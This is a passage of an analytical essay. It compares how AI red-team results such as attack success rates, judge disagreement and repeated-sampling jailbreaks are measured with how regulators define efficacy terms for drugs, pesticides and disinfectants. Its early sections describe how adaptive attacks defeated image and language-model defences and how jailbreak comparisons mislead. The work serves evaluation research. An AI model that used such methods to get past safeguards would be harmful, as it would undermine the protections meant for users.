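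The best-known case where the two tests disagree comes from image classifiers. By 2013, researchers had found that small, deliberate changes to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it, and many people then proposed defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were supposed to hold against an attacker with full access to the network.

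Seven of the nine defences hid the information that standard attacks use to find a damaging change, but did not remove the damaging changes themselves. They looked robust because the standard attacks failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed attacks suited to each way of hiding this information and showed that such defences can be defeated. In terms of the small-change definition, the earlier testers had looked for an altered photograph with a different label, failed to find one, and concluded too quickly that none existed.

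In 2025, researchers retested twelve defences for language models, and attackers who adapted to them got past most of them. NIST wants tests of AI agents to keep changing, because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets. It recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences.

A stronger attacker doesn't always make a better test, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If it failed against a particular model, evaluators would learn nothing about whether that model was safe. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a failure would be nine times as likely with a safe model. If the rates were 90% and 85%, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely, and five failures in a row would still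 be weaker evidence than a single failure in the 90-and-10 case. These rates are illustrative, but they show that readers who are given an attack success rate also need to know how often the same attack succeeds against a system that everyone accepts as safe.

### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur lists the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (what the attacker wants and can do) and the way testers sample attempts as parts of the test. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of rates is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They argue that published comparisons often fail to meet these conditions.

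Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new jailbreak worked on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. Huang and colleagues had generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and used a program to pick the most promising, but had generated only one answer with the established method. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the gap may be due more to repetition than to the method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

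They also tested repeated requests without any jailbreak. They put 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one compliant answer. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about as many attempts, and the best one reached 88%. The two results used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an attack succeeded), so the five-point gap isn't exact. But most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%, worse than plain repetition.

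Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, so a model that answered them hadn't failed. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly didn't. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy.

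A judge's mistakes can also favour one model. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, 50 of them harmful. For model A, the judge correctly flags 38 harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so 46 attacks appear to succeed. For model B, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, so 60 appear to succeed. The models are equally vulnerable and the judge is right about 80 of each model's 100 answers, but B looks much worse. These rates come from a hypothetical case by Chouldechova and colleagues, who recommend that testers report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

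*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters by scoring the same answers with eight automated judges of kinds that earlier researchers had used. The answers came from a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 model attacked with the same method, 520 from each. On the Llama 3 answers, one judge counted 10 successes (1.9%) and another counted 40 (7.7%). Wan labelled the answers by hand and counted 26 (5.0%).

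Those two judges also gave opposite rankings of the models' robustness. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite rated Llama 2 more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2). After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the OpenAI gap was statistically significant. Wan's own labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed 14 Llama 3 answers that complied with requests for misinformation, and OpenAI's tool had flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons.

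The attack success rate also depends on the score at which an attack counts as successful. One judge rated each answer from 1 to 5. Counting every answer rated 3 or higher as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s gave 1.3%.

Part of this disagreement is error, and part comes from different definitions of success. Some judges check whether the model did what the attacker asked, and others check whether the answer is unsafe. An obviously absurd fake news story might count as a success under one test and a failure under the other. Researchers often don't say which test they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted an earlier definition or left it to the judge to define harm.

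The experiment is small, with two older models and one person's labels as the reference, but some of its results are encouraging. The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. When Wan and colleagues tried a second attack, every judge rated it 58 to 91 percentage points more effective than the first. Large differences can therefore persist when the judge changes, though differences of a few points may not. A developer that tests its old and new models side by side, with the same attacks, number of attempts and judge, avoids most of these problems, but they can all affect a comparison of 2% in one company's system card with 5% in another's.

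### A proof for every input up to a set size

Tests of this kind try only some of the possible inputs. In a later part of its robustness series, ISO/IEC (2023) distinguishes between showing statistically that a system maintains its performance and proving it. A draft of another part in the series assigns formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, to small variations around an input. It recommends statistics for a wider range of conditions, because a neural network can have too many possible inputs to check them all.

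Properties of ordinary software are easier to prove. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that the libraries met them, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, as the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software").

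The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. For each one, they show that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. One bug that Claude found during this work, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, and ordinary testing had missed it for years.

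Within these limits, repeated attempts don't help an attacker. The chance of causing a crash is 0 on each attempt, so the chance of causing one in k attempts, 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ, is also 0. Adapting doesn't help either, because the proof covers whatever input the attacker would choose. A developer could not yet prove the same about a language model's refusals, because "gives harmful help", unlike "exits normally" for a program, has no exact meaning that eight judges could agree on.

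The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with all their code built in, running in a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover files of 64 MB or more, or real Linux systems that behave differently from the model. A library could also meet the specification and still return a wrong answer, as long as it didn't crash.

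## How regulators have defined "mitigate", "control" and "prevent"

Two American laws use "mitigate" to help define which products the government regulates. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Definitions; generally*) defines drugs to include any article "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". Pesticide law (U.S. Code, *Definitions*) covers any substance "intended for preventing, destroying, repelling, or mitigating any pest". Neither definition sets a minimum effect, so a product sold to shorten colds is a drug however little it shortens them.

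Both definitions depend on intended use, so a product doesn't have to work to meet them. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Label Review Training*, a product is a pesticide if its label or distributor claims that it works as one, if it consists of active ingredients with no other commercially valuable use, or if its distributor knows that buyers will use it as a pesticide. Coloured water sold as a weedkiller would therefore be a pesticide. Similarly, a measure in a safety report can be called a "mitigation" because it is meant to reduce a risk, even if it doesn't.

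Effectiveness is a separate question. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only if "substantial evidence" from laboratory studies and clinical trials shows that it is safe and effective. Pesticide labels may not contain false or misleading statements. But if a product labeled to "mitigate" mildew reduced it by 5%, the statutory definition wouldn't be enough to decide whether the label was false.

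American regulators do require specific results before a product's label can use certain other words, including some on disinfectants and sunscreens. A food label may call a product "high" in a nutrient only if it contains at least 20% of the daily reference value. The FDA had no such figure for "mitigate" when a dispute over saw palmetto, a palm extract, forced it to decide which claims the word covers.

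### "Mitigate or treat" versus "reduce the risk"

Until 1984, the FDA treated a claim that a food reduced the risk of a disease as a drug claim. That year Kellogg advertised that the fibre in a cereal helped reduce the risk of several cancers. The National Cancer Institute and the Federal Trade Commission endorsed the claim, and the FDA let it stand. In 1990 Congress created a category for such statements, the health claim, which "characterizes the relationship" between a nutrient and a disease or health-related condition. A food with an authorised health claim does not need approval as a drug.

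The definitions of health claims and drug claims overlap. "Fibre prevents cancer" fits the definition of a health claim because it describes a relationship between a nutrient and a disease. It also fits the definition of a drug claim, which includes "prevention". "Fibre cures cancer" fits both definitions as well.

In May 1999, the physician Julian Whitaker and others asked the FDA to let saw palmetto labels carry the health claim that 320 mg a day may improve urine flow and reduce urgency and night-time urination in men with a mildly enlarged prostate. The FDA missed its deadline because it could not decide whether a claim about an existing disease could be a health claim. It held a public meeting on the question and refused the petition in May 2000.

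In its letter of refusal, the FDA noted that every health claim it had authorised since 1990 concerned the risk of getting a disease. Whitaker's claim concerned men who already had a disease, so the FDA classed it as a claim to treat or mitigate disease, which is allowed only for drugs. The agency conceded that it "has not defined the exact meaning" of "treat", "mitigate" and "cure", or how far they overlap. The refusal didn't depend on those definitions, because all three words describe an effect on an existing disease.

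In a 1990 rule on non-prescription drugs, the FDA concluded that saw palmetto "probably" gave some "minimal" relief of symptoms, but that the trials did not provide enough evidence of "adequate and meaningful clinical improvement". Minimal relief is still mitigation in the ordinary sense of the word, but it was not enough for the FDA to call the product effective.

The FDA had several reasons for drawing the line between existing disease and future risk. In the 1990 congressional debates, every example of a health claim involved prevention, and so did the ten possible claims that Congress told the agency to investigate. The FDA also worried that men would take saw palmetto for symptoms caused by cancer and see a doctor too late. About 94% of prescription drugs were for treating disease, and the FDA argued that companies would seldom go through the longer and more expensive drug approval process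 if they could sell treatments with health claims instead.

Whitaker sued and lost. But the D.C. Circuit's *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004) was hardly an endorsement of the FDA's reasoning. The statute says a supplement with an authorised health claim is not a drug "solely because" its label contains that claim, and the judges considered three ways to read this:

- A health claim can help to show that a product is a drug but can't prove it alone. In practice, though, the label may be the only evidence of what the product is for.
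- An authorised health claim doesn't protect a seller who makes a separate drug claim. But on Whitaker's broad definition, any drug claim about a nutrient would also be a health claim.
- Some health claims are exempt from the drug definition and others are not, and the FDA chooses which. This was the FDA's reading, but Congress had given no principle for making the choice.

The judges called all three readings problematic but accepted the third because of Chevron deference, a doctrine from a 1984 Supreme Court case. Under Chevron, if Congress's meaning was unclear, a court accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if another reading was better. The judges wrote of the FDA's reasons, "None of these is a knock-down argument", but they found that the legislative history and statutory context together made the reading reasonable.

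Whitaker had also argued that prevention and treatment blur into each other. The judges agreed that the two may often overlap, but replied that the existence of dawn and dusk doesn't make it absurd to distinguish day from night. Likewise, a line between "mitigated" and "not mitigated" can be useful even if some cases near it are hard to place.

A seller can make a drug claim without using the word "mitigate". The FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) gives "reduces cholesterol" as an implied disease claim, because high cholesterol is closely associated with heart disease. "Maintains cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range" can be acceptable. The FDA considers what the label implies in context, rather than whether it uses a particular verb. If a rule for AI developers covered only the word "mitigate", they could easily evade it with a synonym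 such as "addressed".

The Constitution also limits the FDA's power over wording. In 1999 the same appeals court held that the agency could not ban health claims with weak scientific support if a disclaimer would prevent consumers from being misled. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Claims on Food and Dietary Supplement Labels* (2024) describes the resulting disclaimers, which roughly indicate how strong the evidence is but not how large the benefit is. A label may link yogurt to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes if it adds that there is "limited" evidence. For green tea and breast or prostate cancer, where the evidence is weaker, the label must say "very little".

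### The end of Chevron deference

In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's arguments persuasive, but they no longer have to accept its reasonable reading just because the text is ambiguous.

Judicial deference had helped the FDA a great deal. The law firm Sidley's *Food, Drug and Medical Device Update* (2024) cites a study of federal appeals since 2000, which found that the FDA had won every case in which the court reached the second step of Chevron, whether the agency's reading was reasonable. Sidley adds that this record discouraged companies from suing.

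*Loper Bright* does not undo *Whitaker*. The Supreme Court said it was not calling earlier *Chevron* decisions into question, and McDermott Will & Emery's *Loper Bright Could Shift Outlook for FDA Legal Challenges* notes that an appeals court's precedents may continue to bind within its own circuit, though they don't bind courts elsewhere. Squire Patton Boggs' *A Loper Brighter Future* considers provisions that courts have already found ambiguous, including the one in *Whitaker*, especially vulnerable to new challenges. A supplement company could therefore bring the saw palmetto argument to a court in another circuit and ask for the best reading of the statute.

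The FDA might still win. Even without deferring to the agency, a judge could be convinced by its arguments about what Congress meant, which rest on the legislative history and the FDA's long practice of treating such products as drugs. The legal scholar Erika Lietzan expects the decision to do the agency less damage than many of her colleagues predict, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicial Deference and FDA* (2026). But in 2004 the judges doubted that the FDA's reasons would have overcome a strong argument from the text, so the outcome could depend on how clear the next court finds it.

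Companies continue to contest these categories. Daily Intake's *Dietary Supplement Companies, Natural Medicine Group Sue FDA Over Health Claims* (2026) describes a lawsuit over 118 proposed claims. In December 2025 the FDA told the plaintiffs that four of the claims were not health claims, and by the plaintiffs' account it refused the other 114, which were based on statements published by federal health agencies. The plaintiffs rely on a procedure that lets a company use a claim based on an official scientific statement 120 days after notifying the FDA. The Congressional Research Service describes that procedure as available for foods but not for supplements.

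Congress could settle the dispute over "mitigate" by defining what the term covers. Until then, the FDA can apply its own interpretation, but a court can replace it.

### Canada's scale for weeds and plant diseases

Canada's federal health department, Health Canada, regulates pesticides. Its *Value Guidelines for New Plant Protection Products and Label Amendments* (2023) set out which efficacy terms a company may put on a label and give approximate figures for how well the product must perform to qualify for each one.

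| Word on the label | Herbicides | Fungicides |
|---|---|---|
| Control | At least 80% | 80% to 100% |
| Suppression | At least 60% | 60% to 80% |
| Partial suppression | 30% to 60% | Below 60% |
| Top growth control | Consistent reduction of a perennial weed's top growth in the year of treatment, with no figure | Not used |

"Partial suppression" is generally available only to non-conventional products, such as those based on plant oils. A conventional fungicide that consistently stays below 60% needs additional evidence of its value.

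The percentages compare treated plots with an untreated check, a plot that gets no product. If the untreated plot has 200 weeds and the treated one has 30, the herbicide has reduced weeds by (200 − 30) / 200, or 85%, which may qualify as "control". With 70 weeds left, the figure would be 65%, which fits "suppression". Counting weeds in the same plot before and after spraying would be less reliable, because a drought could kill half of them and its effect would be mistaken for the herbicide's. The untreated plot has the same role as a model without its safeguards in an AI test.

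Because weeds grow back, testers in herbicide field trials typically assess the plots 7 to 14 days after treatment, again at 21 to 35 days, and again at 42 to 56 days. To claim season-long control of an annual weed, a company also needs results from near crop maturity. For perennial weeds, the results a year later help determine the claim. A herbicide that scored 85% after ten days but 55% after fifty would have a poor case for claiming "control", despite the good first result.

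A company that relies on herbicide trials alone needs five trials if it has to justify the dose and three if it doesn't. The results should cover the range of conditions in which Canadian farmers will use the product.

For fungicides, testers measure either how many plants are diseased or how much plant tissue is affected. They record the disease level on the day of the first application or the day before, on the day of each later application, and 7 to 14 days after the last one. Both "control" and "suppression" require disease levels significantly below those in untreated plots when disease pressure is moderate to high. If there is little disease in the field, a weak fungicide can look as good as a strong one, so Health Canada advises testers to add the fungus where they can't confirm that it is present. Similarly, a weak AI filter can look as good as a strong one if nobody has seriously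 tried to get past it.

This is close to a protocol-linked definition, but the scale has no rule for combining trials. Suppose a herbicide scores 95%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 45% in five trials. The average is 82%, but a farmer whose field resembled the fifth one might get only about 45%. Health Canada requires a "consistent" level of performance, which probably counts against the product, but it doesn't say how much variation is too much. Companies can also supplement trials, or in some cases replace them, with published papers, scientific arguments or a product's record in other countries, so two products with the same word on the label may have quite different evidence behind them.

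Health Canada calls the percentages "a general guideline". When it chooses the label claim, it considers trial results, market expectations and the performance of registered products. How much weed control is needed depends on the crop, its value, how well it competes with weeds, how aggressive the weed is and what alternatives farmers have. Health Canada's earlier directive, *Efficacy Guidelines for Plant Protection Products* (2003), warned that 80% control may be too little where growers can tolerate almost no surviving weeds. For example, wild oats in a field of forage grass can contaminate the seed and make it harder to sell.

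### No single figure for insects

For insecticides, Health Canada defines "control" as consistently reducing pest numbers or damage to a "commercially acceptable level". It sets no percentage because the acceptable level depends on the type of damage, the number of pests at which losses become serious, how much damage the crop can tolerate and how well other treatments work.

Its main example is the codling moth, whose larvae damage the apples a grower wants to sell. Suppose the moth would ruin 40% of an untreated crop. An insecticide that reduced the damage by 80% would still leave 8% of the apples ruined, which might be far too many for a buyer. Now suppose another insect eats 40% of the leaves on a crop that can lose 15% of them without losing yield. The same 80% reduction would leave 8% leaf damage, which would not reduce the yield. Even a 65% reduction, which leaves 14%, would be enough.

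The herbicide scale mostly matches "reduced", one of the five senses of "mitigated", and the insecticide rule matches another, "within tolerance". The insecticide rule is closer to what a farmer cares about, but a reader can't apply it without knowing the tolerance for each crop and pest.

A company can still sell an insecticide that falls short of "control" with a claim of "suppression" if the product has some other benefit, such as helping to slow resistance by working in a new way, or sparing the insects that eat the pest. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of "suppression" for a safeguard that helps but falls short of "mitigated".

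### What changed between 2003 and 2023

Health Canada replaced the 2003 directive in 2016 and made minor amendments in 2023. Most of the herbicide figures stayed the same, but the evidence behind them and the wording around them changed.

| | 2003 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide "control" | At least 80% | Generally at least 80% |
| Herbicide "suppression" | At least 60% | Generally at least 60% |
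| Herbicide "partial suppression" | No such claim | 30% to 60% |
| "Top growth control" | 80% | No figure |
| Herbicide trials | Ten, over at least two years | Five or three, if trials are the only evidence |
| Fungicide "control" | No general figure, but 95% for some seed-borne diseases | 80% to 100% |
| Insecticide "control" | Commercially acceptable level | Commercially acceptable level |

A herbicide company now needs at most half as many trials as before to claim "control". That doesn't necessarily make the claim less trustworthy, since Health Canada also considers other evidence, but a definition that consisted only of "at least 80%" would not have shown this change. Health Canada headed the herbicide figures "Performance standards" in 2003. The newer heading is "Performance indicators", and the definition of "control" now refers to commercial standards and market expectations before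 it gives the number.

Health Canada's guidance on fungicides became less specific. In 2003, it gave examples for particular diseases. A product had to reduce bunt or loose smut, two diseases carried by seed, by at least 95%, while a lower figure could be enough for leaf spots, which reduce yield but don't affect seed quality. The newer scale covers fungicides in general and is easier to use, but it no longer shows that some diseases require a reduction of more than 80%, even though the agency still says that the threshold varies with the disease and the crop.

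The insecticide rule hardly changed. Health Canada apparently found no general figure worth adding in two decades, although it added one for fungicides.

Neither Canada's 2003 directive nor its newer guidelines give differing interpretations of "control" among companies or officials as a reason for introducing the scale. The directive's stated aims were to outline the requirements for trials, describe how the agency evaluates data, and explain when companies can submit less of it. The newer guidelines emphasise flexibility, a lighter burden on applicants and alignment with other countries. The closest either comes to mentioning such a problem is the directive's aim that label claims should "reflect the actual performance of the product". The Canadian scale shows that a regulator can attach numbers to efficacy terms and keep most of them for twenty years, but it isn't evidence that disagreement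 over the words made the numbers necessary.

### Australia's label-claim criterion

In the 2003 directive, Health Canada defined efficacy as a product's ability to fulfil the claims on its label. The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA) applies a similar legal test, under which a product used according to its label must meet every efficacy claim on that label.

This criterion is only as exact as the claim. A trial could show fairly directly whether a product meets a label claim to reduce aphid numbers by 70% within a week. To test the claim "controls aphids", someone would first have to decide what "controls" requires, because the criterion sets no percentage for it. The APVMA publishes further guidelines for particular kinds of product, but its general approach is to weigh the evidence.

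A new active ingredient may need up to ten supportive trials for each combination of crop and major pest, while a new formulation of an existing one generally needs at least three. A product that works consistently under heavy pest attack needs fewer trials than one with variable results. Testimonials aren't enough on their own. If the trials included too few pests to test the product properly, the APVMA may narrow the label claim to what the evidence supports.

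Australian law also requires applicants to submit any information they have that may count against registration, including their less successful trials. This matters for any efficacy term, whether or not it has a numerical threshold. Without it, a company could run twenty trials, submit the best five, and meet an 80% threshold with a product that usually fell short of it.

Two of the APVMA's rules apply to claims that a new product is as good as an old one. First, the company can't rely on trials so variable that they would miss a real difference. If the old product achieves 85% control and the new one 70%, but results vary so much from plot to plot that the gap isn't statistically significant, the trials haven't shown that the products are equivalent. Second, equivalence may not be enough if both products work poorly. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those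 in 5.1 would have to satisfy both rules.

### Prevention, control and treatment in animals

In veterinary medicine, "control" has yet another meaning. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) defines three reasons for giving antimicrobials, the drugs that kill or slow bacteria and other microbes. For a group of animals, the reason depends on which animals are already ill or infected.

| Term | State of the group | Who gets the drug |
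|---|---|---|
| Prevention | No animal shows evidence of disease or infection, but the vet expects some | The group |
| Control | Some animals show evidence of disease or infection | The group, to reduce new cases |
| Treatment | Some animals show evidence of disease | Only those animals |

The same drug at the same dose could count as prevention, control or treatment, depending on which animals are ill and which are medicated. Suppose a farmer has 500 pigs. If none is ill but the vet expects an outbreak, medicating all of them is prevention. If ten fall ill, medicating the whole herd is control, and medicating only those ten is treatment.

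These veterinary definitions don't depend on how well the drug works. If a vet medicated a healthy herd and every pig fell ill a week later, the vet would still have used the drug for prevention. By contrast, a Canadian herbicide that left every weed standing could not claim "control". A reader who knew "control" from only one of these fields would misunderstand it in the other, and AI developers use "controlled" without having agreed on either field's meaning.

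The AVMA, unlike the FDA, associates "mitigate" with prevention. It defines prevention for an individual animal as giving an antimicrobial "to mitigate the risk" of disease that the vet expects. The FDA grouped "mitigate" with "treat" because it was considering mitigating a disease that a person already has. Both uses are correct, because one can mitigate a disease or the risk of one. AI developers usually write about mitigating risks, which by the FDA's distinction is closer to prevention than to treatment.

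Unlike Health Canada, the AVMA's committee gave confusion as a reason for defining its terms. Smith, Gaunt and colleagues (2019), in *The AVMA's Definitions of Antimicrobial Uses for Prevention, Control, and Treatment*, wrote that concise definitions were necessary "to avoid confusion" and to help vets communicate their intentions. The committee was also defending its view that prevention, control and treatment can all be responsible uses of antimicrobials. Some lawmakers and the World Health Organization seemed to regard prevention as less appropriate than treatment, and the committee considered such rankings misguided.

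The AVMA is a professional association, so its definitions are not legally binding. The European Union's Regulation 2019/6, which has applied since January 2022, makes a similar distinction and attaches legal consequences to it. It refers to preventive use as prophylaxis, which means giving a medicine before clinical signs of disease appear. Metaphylaxis corresponds roughly to the AVMA's "control" and requires a diagnosis of clinical disease in part of the group. Vets may use antimicrobials for prophylaxis only in exceptional cases, when the risk of infection is very high and the consequences are likely to be severe, and they may use antibiotics this way only for individual animals. They may use antimicrobials for metaphylaxis when the risk of spread is high and there is no appropriate alternative.

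The two sets of definitions don't quite match. Suppose laboratory tests find an infection in ten of the 500 pigs, but none looks ill. By the AVMA's definition, medicating the herd would be control, because evidence of infection is enough. Under the EU regulation it would probably be prophylaxis, because no animal has clinical disease, and a vet could not give the whole herd antibiotics on that basis. The regulation also doesn't quantify "high" or "very high" risk, so where it does allow group treatment, the vet has to judge whether the risk is high enough.

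## Words defined by a test: "disinfectant", "water resistant" and "abuse-deterrent"

The EPA regulates both weedkillers and disinfectants as pesticides, but it ties the words on disinfectant labels much more strictly to laboratory results. A farmer can see within weeks whether weedkiller has worked, but a nurse who disinfects a bed rail can't see whether any bacteria survived. The FDA similarly ties "water resistant" on sunscreens to test results, and it has a looser definition of "abuse-deterrent" for opioid painkillers. Those painkillers are the closest of the three to an AI safeguard because people deliberately try to defeat the deterrent.

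### "Sanitizer", "disinfectant" and "sterilant"

The EPA accepts "sanitizer", "disinfectant" and "sterilant" as names for specific levels of effect if test data support them. A sanitizer reduces the number of bacteria on a surface. A disinfectant destroys particular kinds of bacteria. A sterilant destroys all microbes, including spores, a dormant form that survives many chemicals. Most of the pass marks in the table come from EPA's *Efficacy Testing Standards for Product Data Call-In Responses* (2014). The figures for sanitizers on floors and similar surfaces come from a summary by Antimicrobial Test Laboratories (2014), a commercial laboratory.

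| Word on the label | Required result | Contact time |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer, surfaces that don't touch food | More than 99.9% fewer bacteria | Under 5 minutes |
| Sanitizer, food surfaces (most products without chlorine or iodine) | 99.999% fewer bacteria | 30 seconds |
| Hospital disinfectant, liquid | Growth from at most 3 of 60 test pieces for one species and 6 of 60 for another | Up to 10 minutes |
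| Sterilant | No surviving spores | Stated on the label, often hours |

EPA (2018) revised its guidelines for disinfectants and sterilants, so some details may have changed since.

To test a liquid hospital disinfectant, a laboratory dries bacteria onto small steel cylinders called carriers. The test is valid only if the carriers hold an average of 1 million to 10 million bacteria each. Technicians soak each carrier in the disinfectant for the time on the label and then put it in a tube of nutrient broth. If anything grows, the carrier is positive. The laboratory tests three batches of the product on two species of bacteria, using 60 carriers per species for each batch, or 360 in all.

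This test is severe because a few surviving bacteria can make a carrier positive. A product that killed 99.999% of a million bacteria would leave ten alive, and nearly every tube would show growth. It could therefore meet the percentage required of a food-surface sanitizer and still fail as a disinfectant. But a disinfectant that needs ten minutes might fail the sanitizer test, which allows only 30 seconds. The disinfectant test requires a more complete kill but can allow more time.

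Companies have to test the weakest version of a disinfectant they might sell. If the product nominally contains 7% active ingredient and the EPA lets the concentration fall to 6.65%, the samples must contain between 6.65% and 6.71%. An equivalent rule for AI would make developers test the least protected version of a model that they offer to customers.

The words also depend on which microbes the company tested. According to EPA's *Consideration of Disinfection Hierarchy Concepts in the Registration of Antimicrobial Products* (2015), a hospital disinfectant has to work against *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, while a "limited" disinfectant needs results for only one species. A company generally has to submit more data to name another microbe on the label, and labels that name forty or more microbes are not unusual.

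A definition tied to named microbes doesn't cover a new one. When Ebola broke out, no product was registered as effective against it. The EPA recommended hospital disinfectants that had passed a test against a virus without an outer envelope, such as norovirus, because such viruses are harder to kill than Ebola. In 2015 the agency considered a broader rule, under which passing a test against one microbe would count for any that were easier to kill. It asked scientists whether the ranking of microbes by how hard they are to kill would hold if the temperature, the surface or the active ingredient changed.

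More recently, the EPA has had to name products that keep working after they dry. A "residual disinfectant" must still kill 99.999% of newly added bacteria up to 24 hours later. JD Supra describes the test, in which technicians repeatedly rub the treated surface, add fresh bacteria and then give the product ten minutes to work. According to the EPA, a coating that lasts for weeks but kills only 99.9% must be called a "supplemental residual antimicrobial product".

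The EPA's training for label reviewers also lists wording to reject. "100% kill" and "complete control" exaggerate what a product can do. "Hospital strength" and "industrial strength" imply that it works better than others, but no test defines either phrase. "Hospital use" is acceptable if it only tells buyers where to use the product. A label may say "controls ticks, which may carry Lyme disease" but not "controls Lyme disease". A company also can't claim that a product works in 30 seconds if it needed two minutes in the test. OpenAI's phrase "our strongest safeguards yet" would probably fail such a review, since it implies a heightened effect without referring to a defined level.

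### The 1990 review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *EPA Lacks Assurance They Work* (1990) concluded that the EPA did not know whether disinfectants killed the germs listed on their labels. The agency had about 4,100 disinfectants on its register, but it had stopped testing disinfectants in 1982, mainly to save money, and relied on data from the companies.

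Scientists had argued for more than a decade about whether the carrier test was reliable. In one study, four manufacturers' laboratories each tested their own company's disinfectant without knowing whose it was, and three failed it. Researchers at the University of North Carolina, funded by the EPA, found that results varied too much between laboratories for the test to be used to approve products or prosecute companies. EPA officials suspected the products instead. A disinfectant that is barely strong enough will pass on some days and fail on others, however good the test is. GAO could not separate valid criticism of the test from the industry's interest in discrediting it.

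The EPA had made matters worse by accepting several tests for the same claim. Companies could choose among three methods to show that a product killed tuberculosis bacteria. One product killed all the bacteria in 10 minutes by one method but took several times as long by another. The EPA accepted the label claim based on the faster result, although it couldn't explain the difference. In Florida, the state couldn't act against a company whose product failed one test for killing fungi, because the EPA had registered the product based on a different test. In both cases, buyers couldn't know which test supported the label claim.

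Asking for new data still had a large effect. The EPA requested it for 144 products that claimed to kill tuberculosis bacteria, and only 44 had satisfied the request by February 1989. The other 100 lost the claim or their registration, at least temporarily. Of the 44 that kept the claim, 19 had their labels changed to specify a different contact time, a higher temperature or both.

Companies could also repeat a test until they got the result they wanted. In 1990 a disinfectant failed if 2 or more of 60 carriers were positive. A weak product that left survivors on 5% of carriers would pass a set of 60 about 19% of the time. If the company ran the set ten times, its chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in repeated attempts.

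GAO found evidence that companies chose which test results to submit. One EPA auditor happened to find failing data for a popular household product whose file contained only passes. Representatives of two companies told GAO that they had obtained both passes and failures and submitted only the passes. Industry members joked about the practice at a national meeting that GAO and EPA staff attended. EPA reviewers could not have detected the practice from the files, because they saw only what companies sent them.

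Nobody knew how many disinfectants on sale were ineffective. Between 1978 and 1982, 42% of the samples tested in the EPA's own laboratory failed. Later failure rates in state laboratories ranged from 2% in Mississippi to about 40% in Virginia, but the states chose and tested products differently. Mississippi picked products at random. Florida, where 22% failed, concentrated on hospital products and those that often failed, although it used a more lenient pass mark than the EPA. Virginia tested products in hard water and with organic matter present, even if their labels didn't claim they worked in those conditions. GAO's figure of up to 20% ineffective products was an informed guess, since it matched an EPA official's estimate from 1983.

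### What the EPA changed

The EPA acted on some of the advice and abandoned much of the rest. GAO's *Disinfectants* (1990), a web page that tracks the review's recommendations, reports that by the mid-1990s the agency had committed about $1.7 million to research on test methods and set up a scientific panel to advise on it. The agency drafted criteria for accepting new tests but lacked the resources to make them official. It arranged for a laboratory to check six to ten sterilants before registration in 1994, then stopped these checks. It also stopped testing disinfectants that were already on sale.

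By 2004 that testing had resumed, under a programme the EPA had started in 1991 in response to GAO. EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Assure Effectiveness of Antimicrobial Pesticide Products* (2010) reported that more than a third of the hospital disinfectants tested since 2004 had failed. The agency had tested 379 of the 656 on its register and had never tested the other 277. In a sample of failed products, the EPA's test came an average of 14 years after registration.

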